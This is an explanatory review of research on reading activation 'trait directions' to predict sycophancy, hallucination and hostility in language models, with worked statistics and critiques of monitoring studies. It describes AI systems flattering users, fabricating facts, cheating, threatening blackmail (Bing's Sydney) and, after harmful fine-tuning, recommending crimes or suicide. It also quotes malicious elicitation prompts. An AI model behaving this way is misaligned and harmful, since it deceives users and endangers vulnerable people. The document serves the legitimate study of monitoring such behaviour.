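# Predicting unprompted sycophancy, hallucination and hostility from a language model's activations

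## Trait directions, projections and what "unprompted" means

A trait direction is a vector in the space of a language model's activations that corresponds to a behavioural trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (making up facts) or hostility. Researchers compute the vector from examples of the model's own answers and can then measure how far the model's activations lie along it at any point in a conversation. Such vectors are best known as "persona vectors", after Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which demonstrated the method on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

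Language models sometimes flatter users, make things up or turn hostile without being prompted to. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego named Sydney, declared its love to users and threatened blackmail. If a model's activations can be used to predict such behavior before it appears in the text, an operator could hold the answer back or pass the question to another model.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

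A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the prompt, computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. Each token has its own activation vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, which the model revises in a fixed series of steps called layers. Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers and Llama 3.3 70B has 80.

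A layer adds to the vector; it does not replace it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, define the residual stream as the activation vector at each layer's output, which is the sum of what entered the layer and what the layer computed. In a standard model each layer makes two such additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

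In these models, the attention step brings in information only from earlier tokens, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) then processes each token separately. A token's vector therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it.

Every layer adds its output to the same stream, so the stream holds subject matter, grammar, facts and tone together. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering at the Source* that knowledge, place, time and truthfulness are intertwined there. To isolate one trait, researchers rely on the observation that many concepts correspond to directions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea to Word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Researchers who use trait directions assume that flattery and malice also correspond to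 directions.

### Building a trait direction

The method starts with a trait's name and a short definition, from which a strong language model writes pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's first message). Izawa and colleagues reprint the prompts for all three traits covered here. For sycophancy, one prompt makes pleasing the user the primary goal, even if accuracy suffers, and the other puts accuracy first, even if that means disagreeing. For hallucination, one prompt tells the model to "make up a plausible answer rather than admitting uncertainty" and the other tells it to admit that it doesn't know. In this literature, the trait that stands in for hostility is called "evil", and its prompts call for malice and for answers that harm people, which is much stronger than rudeness or a flash of temper.

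The model then answers a set of questions under both kinds of prompt. Five pairs of prompts and 20 questions give 200 answers, half under each kind of prompt. The questions don't mention the trait but give the model a chance to show it. A typical question asks what to do about a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Under the malicious prompt, the model may advise keeping the money and returning the wallet empty.

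A model may ignore its instruction, or follow it and produce gibberish. A second language model, the judge, therefore scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the intended behaviour and again for coherence, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues keep only the answers that pass 50 on both. Sometimes no answers pass this filter. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract an "evil" direction from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, but it refused to write any malicious answers, so they had to take the direction from a fine-tuned variant of the same model. The method requires a model that shows the bad behaviour when instructed, so a monitor for hostility is hardest to build for the models with the most thorough safety training.

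For each surviving answer the researchers take the residual-stream vector of every answer token at a given layer and average them, which gives one vector per answer. They average again within each side, and subtract:

v = (mean over answers with the trait) − (mean over answers without it)

Both sets of responses answer the same questions, so most of the vectors' information about topics such as wallets or essays cancels, leaving whatever differs systematically between the two sets. The procedure involves no training, unlike a trained probe, which is a classifier fitted to labelled activations.

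Subtraction yields one vector per layer, so researchers have to choose a layer. According to Lambert, they usually choose the one where steering (adding a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model writes) raises the trait most. In a search of every fourth layer, this was layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B for sycophancy and evil, layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B for hallucination, and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B for all three traits. Izawa and colleagues found that the direction changes sharply at one layer (20 in the Qwen model, 14 in the Llama model) and barely changes after that, so a vector from an early layer is a poor approximation of one from a late layer.

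*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) chooses the layer by another criterion. It studies emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data such as insecure code. The direction comes from the misaligned and aligned answers of one fine-tuned model, and the paper uses the layer that best separates the two groups. This criterion seems better for a monitor, which has to tell answers apart and doesn't have to change them. But anyone who picks the layer using the same answers on which they report the monitor's accuracy will overstate that accuracy.

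Steering also tests whether v is related to the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their directions with random ones and with directions computed after shuffling the answers' labels, and found that the real directions changed the trait three to ten times as much. This is good evidence of a causal connection, but weaker evidence that v can be used for monitoring, because steering along v could produce flattery even if the model's activations change little along v when it flatters without steering.

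### Reading a projection

The reading itself is a single number. Take the model's current activation h and compute the length of its component along v:

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Here h · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and ‖v‖ is the length of v. For example, if v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and h = (2, 1), the dot product is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10 and the projection is 10/5 = 2. The cosine also divides by the length of h, so it measures only how closely the two vectors point the same way. In this example h has length √5 ≈ 2.24, so the cosine is 2/2.24 ≈ 0.89.

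Now suppose the model is also processing unrelated content, which adds 5 units along the direction (0.8, −0.6). The activation h becomes (6, −2). Its dot product with v is still 18 − 8 = 10, and the projection is still 2.0. The cosine drops to 0.32 because h is now much longer and mostly unrelated to the trait.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the activations of three models as they played 275 characters, from editor to leviathan. The resulting components accounted for between 19 and 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chat answers. They suggest that the rest concerns the content and syntax of the answer. A cosine would vary with that content and syntax too, which is a reason to prefer the projection.

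However, the projection is unaffected only by content at right angles to v, which the toy case deliberately used. If the same 5 units had pointed along (1, 0), the activation would have been (7, 1) and the projection 5.0, an increase of 3 with no change in the trait. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, but the subjects people raise with a chatbot are not random directions. A topic that points partly along v will raise the projection for every answer about it. Interpreting a projection of 2.0 also requires comparing it with the projections from the same model at the same layer on ordinary material.

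Researchers take the reading at one of two points. A pre-response reading uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any of its answer. Anthropic reports that the persona vector is already active at this point. A response reading averages the activations over all the tokens of the answer or over the first few. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) uses response readings on a model whose fine-tuning made it turn evil whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Answers with larger average projections on the evil direction showed the trait more strongly, and without the trigger both the projections and the trait stayed near their baseline.

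### Scoring the answers

Testing whether a reading predicts a trait requires a measure of the trait that does not come from the activations. Nearly everyone uses a trait score from a judge model. The judge gets a definition of the trait, the question and the answer, and returns either a number from 0 (absent) to 100 (strongly present) or a note that the answer was a refusal.

The instructions in Izawa and colleagues' version describe hallucination as making up details to appear knowledgeable when uncertain. The judge is given no reference answer, so it can detect a fabrication only if it already has the correct information or if the answer looks made up. Other research on hallucination marks answers right or wrong against a known solution. An answer can be wrong without being a bluff, so a reading that tracks one does not necessarily track the other.

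To check a judge model against people, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rated 200 randomly chosen answers for evilness by hand. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with GPT-5.4's (0.60 by rank). Two other judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well as the people did, with an average correlation of 0.62 over 1,000 answers.

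Other studies report much higher agreement between people and model judges. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found 91 per cent agreement with GPT-4.1-mini, with sycophancy at 90 to 93 per cent and evil at 93 to 97 per cent. However, their raters compared pairs in which the judge had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70. Lu and colleagues found 91.6 per cent agreement on 200 answers, but their raters were judging the harmfulness of responses to jailbreak prompts, many of which are blatant. Li and colleagues drew their answers at random, including the middling ones, which is closer to what a monitor would face because unprompted flattery tends to be mild.

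Errors in the judge's trait scores limit how well an accurate reading can correlate with them. A reading that perfectly reproduced the human ratings in Li and colleagues' sample would correlate with the judge's scores at only 0.61. If the judge scores florid style as sycophancy, its errors will also inflate the correlation for any reading that responds to florid style.

Correlation suits a trait score that runs from 0 to 100. An alarm has to sort responses into two groups, and the usual measure for that is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen response with the trait gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three flattering responses have readings of 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4, and two honest ones have 0.9 and 0.1. The flattering response has the higher reading in five of the six possible pairs of a flattering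 and an honest response, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Calculating it requires first deciding which responses count as flattering, and a cutoff at a trait score of 50 is common.

### Instructed, invited and sampled traits

"Predicting a trait" can mean three rather different achievements, and the same AUROC would deserve a different reaction in each.

A trait is easiest to predict when the system prompt asks for it. If the prompt tells the model to flatter, the reading is high and the model flatters. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested such readings with system prompts written to express each trait at five levels, with five prompts per level. The readings rose with the level, though only weakly for hallucination, which the paper attributes to that trait's complexity. The regression relates the readings to the levels written into the prompts and doesn't use the model's answers. Results like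 this show that the direction registers an instruction, which an operator could also find by reading the system prompt.

A harder case is a trait that the context encourages but nobody requests. For example, when a user confidently states a false belief and asks a follow-up question, the model may correct the belief or go along with it. Similarly, a question about an obscure person can lead the model to invent details. These traits are unprompted in the sense that no instruction asked for them, but some prompts make them more likely than others, and a reading of the activations can predict them well by detecting that difference between prompts.

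Lu and colleagues found that a conversation can shift a model's projection by inviting a change of character, without instructing the model to change. They had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with a model that had no system prompt, running 100 conversations on each of four subjects. They measured the model's projection on the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates its default assistant character from the other characters it can play. The model stayed near its default in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when the user worked through emotional troubles or pressed it about its own nature.

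They then predicted the reading from the text of the user's latest message, using a small model that turns text into vectors, and explained 53 to 77 per cent of its variance. Much of the reading could therefore be predicted from the transcript alone. For invited traits, a fair test compares the trait direction with a classifier that needs little compute and uses only the prompt. A study without this comparison has not shown that the internal state adds any predictive information.

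Prediction is hardest when the prompt is fixed and only the sampled answers differ. A model draws its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes, so the same question sent ten times can produce three flattering answers and seven honest ones. A classifier given only the prompt cannot predict which answers will be flattering.

### Predicting a rate and predicting a response

A pre-response reading also cannot distinguish between the ten answers. The text up to the last prompt token is the same each time, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so nothing in the answer can affect that last prompt token's vector. Random sampling begins only with the first token of the answer. The reading is therefore the same for all ten answers, apart from hardware rounding, and its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5, with ties counted as half.

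What the reading can do is predict how often the trait will appear. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, make this the definition of the task. Before the model answers, they argue, the thing to estimate is the probability of a wrong answer under the model's own distribution:

p* = Σ p(a | x) · 1[a is wrong], summed over all possible answers a to the prompt x

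The bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Earlier studies labelled each prompt by whether the model's most probable answer was correct, which can badly misrepresent how often the model is wrong. If the right answer has a probability of 20 per cent and eighty different wrong ones have 1 per cent each, the most probable answer is right but the error rate is 80 per cent. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sample ten answers per prompt and use the share that is wrong. That estimate is correct on average but imprecise. If the true error rate is 30 per cent, its standard error is about 14 percentage points.

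A prompt's rate can still help predict individual answers if rates differ widely between prompts. Suppose half of a set of prompts bring flattery 10 per cent of the time and the other half 60 per cent, and that a pre-response reading separates the two kinds of prompt without error. Its AUROC over the individual answers is 0.77, the highest any pre-response reading can reach on that set. The maximum would be 1 if the rates were 0 and 100 per cent, and 0.5 if every prompt had the same rate. An AUROC of 0.77 from a pre-response reading might therefore be mediocre or the best possible, and finding out which requires sampling repeatedly from each prompt to estimate the rates.

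Li and colleagues took models with emergent misalignment and predicted how evil their answers to each of 822 prompts would be from the distance between the prompt's activation and the centre of the harmful training prompts' activations. They took the activations from the model before the harmful fine-tuning, mostly at each prompt's last token. The average rank correlation was −0.73, so answers to more distant prompts tended to be less evil. But they sorted the prompts by distance into bins of up to 20 and reported the mean score for each bin. If they computed the correlation over those means, as their description suggests, it shows that distance predicts the average behaviour across a batch of similar prompts, and the correlation for a single answer would be lower.

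Only a reading taken from the response can separate the three flattering answers from the seven honest ones, because the activations over an answer depend on what that answer contains. Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared trained probes on the prompt with methods that also use the answer. On SQuAD, a set of questions with short answers, the best prompt-only method trailed by 0.5 to 10.8 AUROC points (on a scale of 100) depending on the model, and on HotpotQA, where questions take several steps of reasoning, by as much as 13.9. A reading averaged over the whole answer is available only after the answer is written, when a judge model could read the text instead. To serve as a warning, the reading has to work from the first few tokens.

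## What the persona-vector monitoring experiment measured

Runjin Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether a reading taken before the response predicts a trait, as part of Anthropic's research on persona vectors. For each of three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), they created system prompts ranging from ones that discourage the trait to ones that encourage it, and combined them with different user questions. They measured the projection of the model's activations onto the trait's persona vector before the model began its answer, and compared it with how strongly the answer showed the trait.

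Projections were high on the prompts that led to evil, sycophantic or made-up answers. Anthropic concludes that the vector "predicts the persona the model will adopt in advance". Its summary shows this in a scatter plot, with one dot per question and a colour for each system prompt, but gives no correlation coefficient.

Some details of the method come from secondary sources. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the researchers took the reading from one selected layer after the last prompt token and that GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers. It describes the result in the same qualitative terms, saying that the trait was stronger when the activation was more similar to the vector. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that the researchers used layer 20 for the Qwen model, which is also where its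 own comparison of the model's trait representations with people's peaked. If Chen and colleagues chose the layer by steering strength, as researchers usually do, the choice did not depend on the monitoring data and should not have inflated the result.

The finding is not trivial, because nothing guaranteed that a trait direction computed from activations averaged over answers would also be meaningful when read at a token in the prompt. But Anthropic lists several ways a deployed model's personality can shift, including side effects of instructions, deliberate jailbreaks and gradual drift over a conversation, and this experiment varied only the instructions. Its graded prompts are milder versions of the opposed prompts that researchers use to extract the direction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) cites the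 experiment as evidence that activations can predict "prompt-induced trait expression", a narrower and more accurate claim than Anthropic's.

### Pooled and within-condition correlation

The pooled correlation is the correlation between reading and trait score across all answers, from every system prompt in such a series. It can differ a great deal from the within-condition correlation, which uses only answers given under the same system prompt. An operator who wants to catch unprompted flattery needs the within-condition correlation, because in deployment the system prompt usually stays the same and doesn't ask for flattery.

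The variances of the projection and the trait score each split into two parts. The between-condition part is the variance of the averages for each system prompt, and the within-condition part is the variance of individual answers around their own prompt's average. Suppose the projection has a variance of 4 between conditions and 1 within them, and the trait score has a variance of 900 between conditions and 225 within them. The standard deviations are then 2 and 1 for the projection, and 30 and 15 for the score. Suppose also that the projection and the score have a correlation of 1 between conditions and 0.2 within them.

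Covariance splits in the same way, and each part is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations:

covariance = (1 × 2 × 30) + (0.2 × 1 × 15) = 60 + 3 = 63

The pooled correlation divides this by the product of the total standard deviations:

√(4 + 1) × √(900 + 225) = √5 × √1125 = 75

pooled correlation = 63 / 75 = 0.84

Of the 63 units of covariance, 60 come from the system prompts. If the within-condition correlation were zero, meaning the reading didn't help predict which answers under a given prompt would show the trait, the pooled correlation would still be 60/75, or 0.80. If the within-condition correlation were −0.2, the pooled correlation would be 0.76, even though higher readings would go with slightly less of the trait under a given prompt, which is the situation that matters. The difference between 0.76 and 0.84 would be hard to see on a scatter plot.

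Across all the answers, the trait score has a standard deviation of 33.5 points, and using the projection to predict the score linearly reduces the typical error to 18.2 points. Among answers under one system prompt, the error falls only from 15 to 14.7 points.

A high pooled correlation doesn't prove that the within-condition correlation is low. With the same variances, 0.84 could also come from a correlation of 0.9 between conditions and 0.6 within them, which would make for a decent monitor. To find the within-condition correlation, the researcher can subtract each condition's average from the readings and scores already collected, then correlate what remains.

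In extreme cases, the pooled correlation and the correlation within each condition have opposite signs, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes a dataset built to show this, in which students' hours of study correlate with their grades at 0.63 overall but at about −0.96 within every subgroup. A strong pooled correlation therefore does not guarantee even a weak positive correlation within each condition, though there is no evidence that trait readings show this reversal.

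Repeated answers to one prompt share the same pre-response reading, so under a fixed system prompt the reading varies only with the user's question. The within-condition correlation therefore tests whether the reading identifies questions that tend to elicit the trait. This is useful, but the reading can't distinguish a flattering answer from other answers to the same prompt.

Errors in the judge model's scores lower the within-condition correlation more than the pooled one. If those errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, they account for 9 per cent of the score variance in the worked example's pooled data but 44 per cent under a single prompt. A reading that tracked the trait perfectly would then reach a correlation of 0.95 in the pooled data and 0.75 under a single prompt, so a low within-condition correlation may be partly due to scoring errors.

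### Spread without instructions

Removing the graded system prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, because other features of a conversation can also affect the readings. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* measured trait readings in Google's Gemma-2-27B-it over 2,940 simulated conversations. When the simulated user had no assigned personality, topic category alone explained between 53 and 64 per cent of the variance in the readings. Creative writing and politics were at opposite ends of an axis from agreeable to antagonistic.

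The readings also respond to something other than an explicit request, which is encouraging for monitoring. The same study gave other simulated users contrasting personalities, such as ironic and diplomatic, and found that the model mirrored them without being told to. The readings differed between the contrasting styles by 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations, and both simple features of the text and a separate judge model confirmed that the answers had changed too.

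However, a correlation pooled over topics has the same weakness as one pooled over system prompts. If political questions produce both higher readings and more hostile answers, the correlation will be strong even if the readings don't help predict which political answers will be hostile. In that case, an operator could predict hostility just as well from a list of risky topics.

Kwon and colleagues deliberately studied differences between prompts, and their figures show how strong this kind of correlation can be. They used inoculation prompting, which aims to limit emergent misalignment. During fine-tuning on harmful data, each example includes a system prompt that calls for the bad behaviour, in this case "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model learns to associate the behaviour with that prompt and mostly behaves well without it. However, certain other prompts bring the behaviour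 back, including some that look harmless, such as "You write secure code" in earlier work that they cite.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on five harmful datasets, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and tested them with varied system prompts. For each system prompt, they sampled 50 answers to every test question and recorded the share that was misaligned. The predictor was the cosine between the activation at the last prompt token and the average activation over the inoculated training examples. Like the persona-vector measurement, it compares the activation at that token with a direction, though this direction doesn't represent a trait.

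The rank correlation between this similarity between activations and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Similarity between the prompts' wording, measured with a model that turns text into vectors, had lower correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a harmless habit, writing in capital letters, the correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.92 for activations and fell to −0.24 and −0.19 for wording.

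This is stronger evidence than a scatter plot over graded prompts, because Kwon and colleagues measured the activations and the behaviour on separate questions and compared the activation reading with the wording of the prompt. A prompt about secure code doesn't request malice, so an operator who only read it would probably miss the danger. The text baselines could have been stronger, since they all measured resemblance to the inoculation prompt and none learned from examples which prompts cause trouble. Still, the activations appear to hold information about a prompt's effect that isn't obvious from its wording.

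Each data point in these correlations is a system prompt rather than a single answer. Activations also reflect what the question is about, so Kwon and colleagues averaged the similarity over many questions to remove that variation. In the worked example, averaging over enough questions would raise the correlation from 0.84 towards 1 without improving the prediction of any single answer.

The experiment's unprompted case is the empty system prompt. Under it, the smaller model's inoculated versions gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 48.1 per cent under the malicious prompt. In the correlation, the empty prompt contributes one point per fine-tuned model, near the bottom of the plot. The correlation does not test whether any reading could identify the few misaligned answers given under the empty prompt, which is what an operator would care about most.

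### The Neural Transparency regression

*Neural Transparency* presents an interface, built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, that is meant to show chatbot designers what a system prompt will do before anyone talks to the chatbot. It displays the projection at the last token of the system prompt as a forecast of the chatbot's personality. To validate the forecast, the researchers regressed the projection on the trait level they had asked Claude Haiku to write into each system prompt, with 25 prompts per trait.

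R² is the share of the variance in the projections that the level explains. It was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. The corresponding correlations, which are the square roots of these values, are about 0.85 to 0.95 for the first five traits, 0.75 for the next two and 0.58 for hallucination.

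These R² values measure how well the instruction predicted the model's activations, not how accurately the activations forecast its behaviour. An R² of 0.90 would be possible even if the model did not follow its system prompt at all, provided that its activations reflected the instruction.

The figures are also probably somewhat high, because the researchers computed the regression at every layer, picked the one with the highest average R² across traits (layer 20 of 26), and reported the fit at that layer on the same prompts. The ranking of traits is uncertain too, since each trait had only 25 prompts. A standard 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.06 to 0.63 for hallucination and 0.25 to 0.78 for sycophancy, so the difference between them could be chance.

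The paper suggests that refusals may have weakened the directions for safety-related traits by leaving fewer usable answers to build them from. This may partly explain the weaker fit for hallucination and sycophancy, but safety training should produce the most refusals for toxicity, which was among the five traits with the best fit. A simpler possibility is that an instruction to be toxic at level 4 has a clearer meaning than an instruction to hallucinate at level 4.

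The researchers also noticed that shorter system prompts gave larger readings than longer ones with the same meaning, and that readings were unstable unless the prompt was written in complete, properly punctuated sentences. These effects matter little when the prompts range from one extreme of a trait to the other. But among ordinary prompts that ask for nothing unusual, differences in length and punctuation could account for much of the remaining variation in the readings.

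The study then used the projections to judge how well people could predict a chatbot's traits. Eighty participants each designed a chatbot for emotional support and guessed how strongly it would show each trait. The paper reports that they misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse, with the projections treated as the "actual" values. If a projection was wrong about how the chatbot would behave, a participant who disagreed with it may have been right.

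### Why steering is a different kind of evidence

Anthropic also tested its vectors by steering, which means adding them to the model's activations. The evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent information. Anthropic describes this as a cause-and-effect relation between the vectors and the model's character, which seems right.

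Even if pushing the activations along v causes flattery, a model whose activations already lie further along v isn't necessarily more likely to flatter. That conclusion also requires natural differences along v to be large compared with everything else that influences flattery.

The numbers from the worked example show how this premise can fail. Suppose each unit of projection causes the trait score to rise by 3 points. A researcher who steers by 10 units will then cause a 30-point jump. Under ordinary prompts, however, the projection has a standard deviation of 1, so it contributes a standard deviation of only 3 points to the score. If unrelated causes contribute a standard deviation of 14.7 points, the total standard deviation is 15 and the correlation is 3/15, or 0.2. The correlation is weak because the projection varies little without steering, even though the direction does affect the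 trait.

Steering can also produce activations that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their example, a network's natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. An intervention that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They then tested three common methods on real networks, including one that shifts activations along a difference between averages, and all three pushed the activations away from their natural distribution.

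They stress that such a shift is often harmless. It becomes a problem when the altered activations switch on pathways that are inactive on natural inputs, because the network can then produce the behaviour the researcher expected through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. If a vector makes a model flatter users in this way, an operator could still learn nothing from it about the model's ordinary flattery.

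Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu then applied distributed alignment search, a method that uses training to find directions that produce a desired output when altered. In one version of the experiment, on a task involving gender, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes worked mainly through the planted pathways. Trait directions are probably less vulnerable to this problem because researchers compute them by subtracting averages, not by searching for whatever changes the output. Some risk remains because researchers choose the layer where steering works best.

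A probe can also rely on features that have little effect on the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a trained probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model follows an instruction to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, to identify the features the probe relied on and those that affected the model's answer. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both groups. Removing these shared features changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent.

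The LessWrong forum post *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat* reports a similar split in a model's tendency to cheat. Steering with an emotion direction moved the cheating rate between 4 and 44 per cent in the main scenario. The author also trained directions to predict cheating from the activations over the response, and subtracted those directions while the model wrote. This changed the cheating rate by less than 10 percentage points in five of six comparisons. The author claims only to have ruled out a large and consistent effect, which is about as much as the data can support.

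An activation direction can predict flattery without causing it, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. Such a direction could work well in a monitor as long as it stays correlated with flattery. So whether a steering test succeeds or fails, the result is not strong evidence for or against using the direction in a monitor.

Steering experiments could be more informative if they used realistic steering strengths. Zeng and colleagues classify 53 traits by their dose-response, meaning how a trait's expression changes with steering strength. For monitoring, the relevant strengths are those no larger than the model's natural variation along the direction under an ordinary prompt. If behaviour barely changes at those strengths, natural variation along the direction can't be causing much of the trait, even if stronger steering has a large effect.

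### Why a reading might generalise anyway

Anthropic's researchers extract the vectors from text that already shows a trait, yet adding the vectors to the model influences the trait, and the vectors also predict how fine-tuning will change it. The researchers call the mechanism unclear but suspect that a persona is a hidden factor that persists over many tokens, so its recent expression predicts its expression in the near future.

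They offer this as an explanation for steering and for fine-tuning, but it would also be a reason to expect unprompted traits to be predictable. If a model slips into a flattering character and stays there for several hundred tokens, an activation reading at any point in that stretch contains information about the rest of it. This would be true whether an instruction, the user's tone or an unlucky early token caused the slip.

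It is plausible that the readings work because a character persists once established, but this would limit them in a way that Anthropic's monitoring experiment could not reveal. A system prompt that encourages flattery establishes the character before the answer starts, so it is already present when the researcher takes the reading. In the first reply to an ordinary question, the model has not yet expressed any trait. If persistence makes the readings work, they should be weakest at that point and improve once the model has begun to flatter, either earlier in the conversation or in the opening words of the answer.

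## Hostile and harmful responses

The clearest cases of unprompted hostility come from emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. When they fine-tuned the model on the same code but presented it as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

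In an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models like this are useful for studying prediction because they give hostile answers to ordinary questions without being instructed to, and do so often enough to study.

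These models are also artificial, because researchers deliberately trained them on harmful data. Wang and colleagues found a more natural case in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It gave misaligned answers to 7 per cent of their test prompts. In about half of those answers, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a personal problem. A detector for hostile responses would need to flag answers like these.

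### The shared misalignment direction

Soligo and colleagues (2025) built a direction for emergent misalignment the way trait directions are built, but from one fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers. No system prompt told the model to misbehave, so the direction can't simply reflect such an instruction. Adding it to an aligned model's activations made that model misaligned.

They also tested the direction by ablation, which removes an activation's component along it:

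h′ = h − (h · u) u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, so the projection of h′ onto u is zero. Ablating the direction made several other misaligned models more aligned, including models trained on different data. When Soligo and colleagues extracted a separate direction from each model, the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. They concluded that models trained on different harmful datasets come to represent misalignment in similar ways. An operator could then compute one direction and use it to monitor every fine-tuned version of the model, even if nobody knew that the training data was harmful.

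Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that the similarity extends to the parts of the model that produce the direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. They then ranked 368 attention heads (parallel units in the attention step) by how far each moved the activations towards the misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three models. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model reduced the share of misaligned answers from 39 to 23 per cent in the medical model, from 51 to 13 in the financial model and from 42 to 11 in the sports model.

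However, all three datasets consist of requests for advice and bad answers to them. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three directions from the same answers, written by the medical model, which probably made the directions more alike. They caution that the directions may partly encode the content or style of those answers.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues dispute the idea of a shared direction and regard emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from training data. Their main evidence is the correlation of −0.73, described earlier, between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answers were. That figure is an average over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best layer for each combination overstates the correlation somewhat, but the relationship held across many layers. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the same distances had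 almost no correlation with evil answers (−0.07), so the result doesn't just reflect prompts that invite evil answers from any model.

Part of the relationship may come from how open-ended the prompts are, which is visible in their text. For the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts also tend to lie closer to the training data, and a request for advice gives a model more room to give a malicious answer than a request for a translation does. For insecure code, Li and colleagues found no strong relationship between open-endedness and closeness to the training data, so open-endedness can't explain the result there.

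The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. They used one minus the cosine, which ignores the activations' length. When they used straight-line distance on a Gemma model trained on insecure code, the correlation changed sign, because that model's activations differ much more in length than in direction. A raw projection also depends on length, so it could have the same problem in this model.

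Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide independent support without averaging over groups of prompts. They asked misaligned models each test question 50 or 100 times, then predicted each question's average score from the prompt's activations in the model before the harmful fine-tuning. On sets of 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harm, the predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores on held-out questions, or correlations of about 0.45 to 0.71. They also point out that the original model doesn't fully determine the scores, because fine-tuning it on different datasets makes it misbehave on different questions.

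Both results concern which questions will draw hostile answers and don't distinguish hostile answers from other answers to the same question. To use distance as a warning, an operator would also have to know which training data was harmful, and could then choose not to deploy the model.

### Directions that disagree

Most of the datasets behind the shared direction had the same format, so Li and colleagues tested the effect of changing it. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, turning each question into a request to complete a function and putting the bad advice in the function's output. They did the same with another dataset that causes emergent misalignment, which contains unpopular aesthetic preferences such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the insecure code as advice. Models trained on the code versions gave misaligned answers about half as often as models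 trained on the advice versions of the same content.

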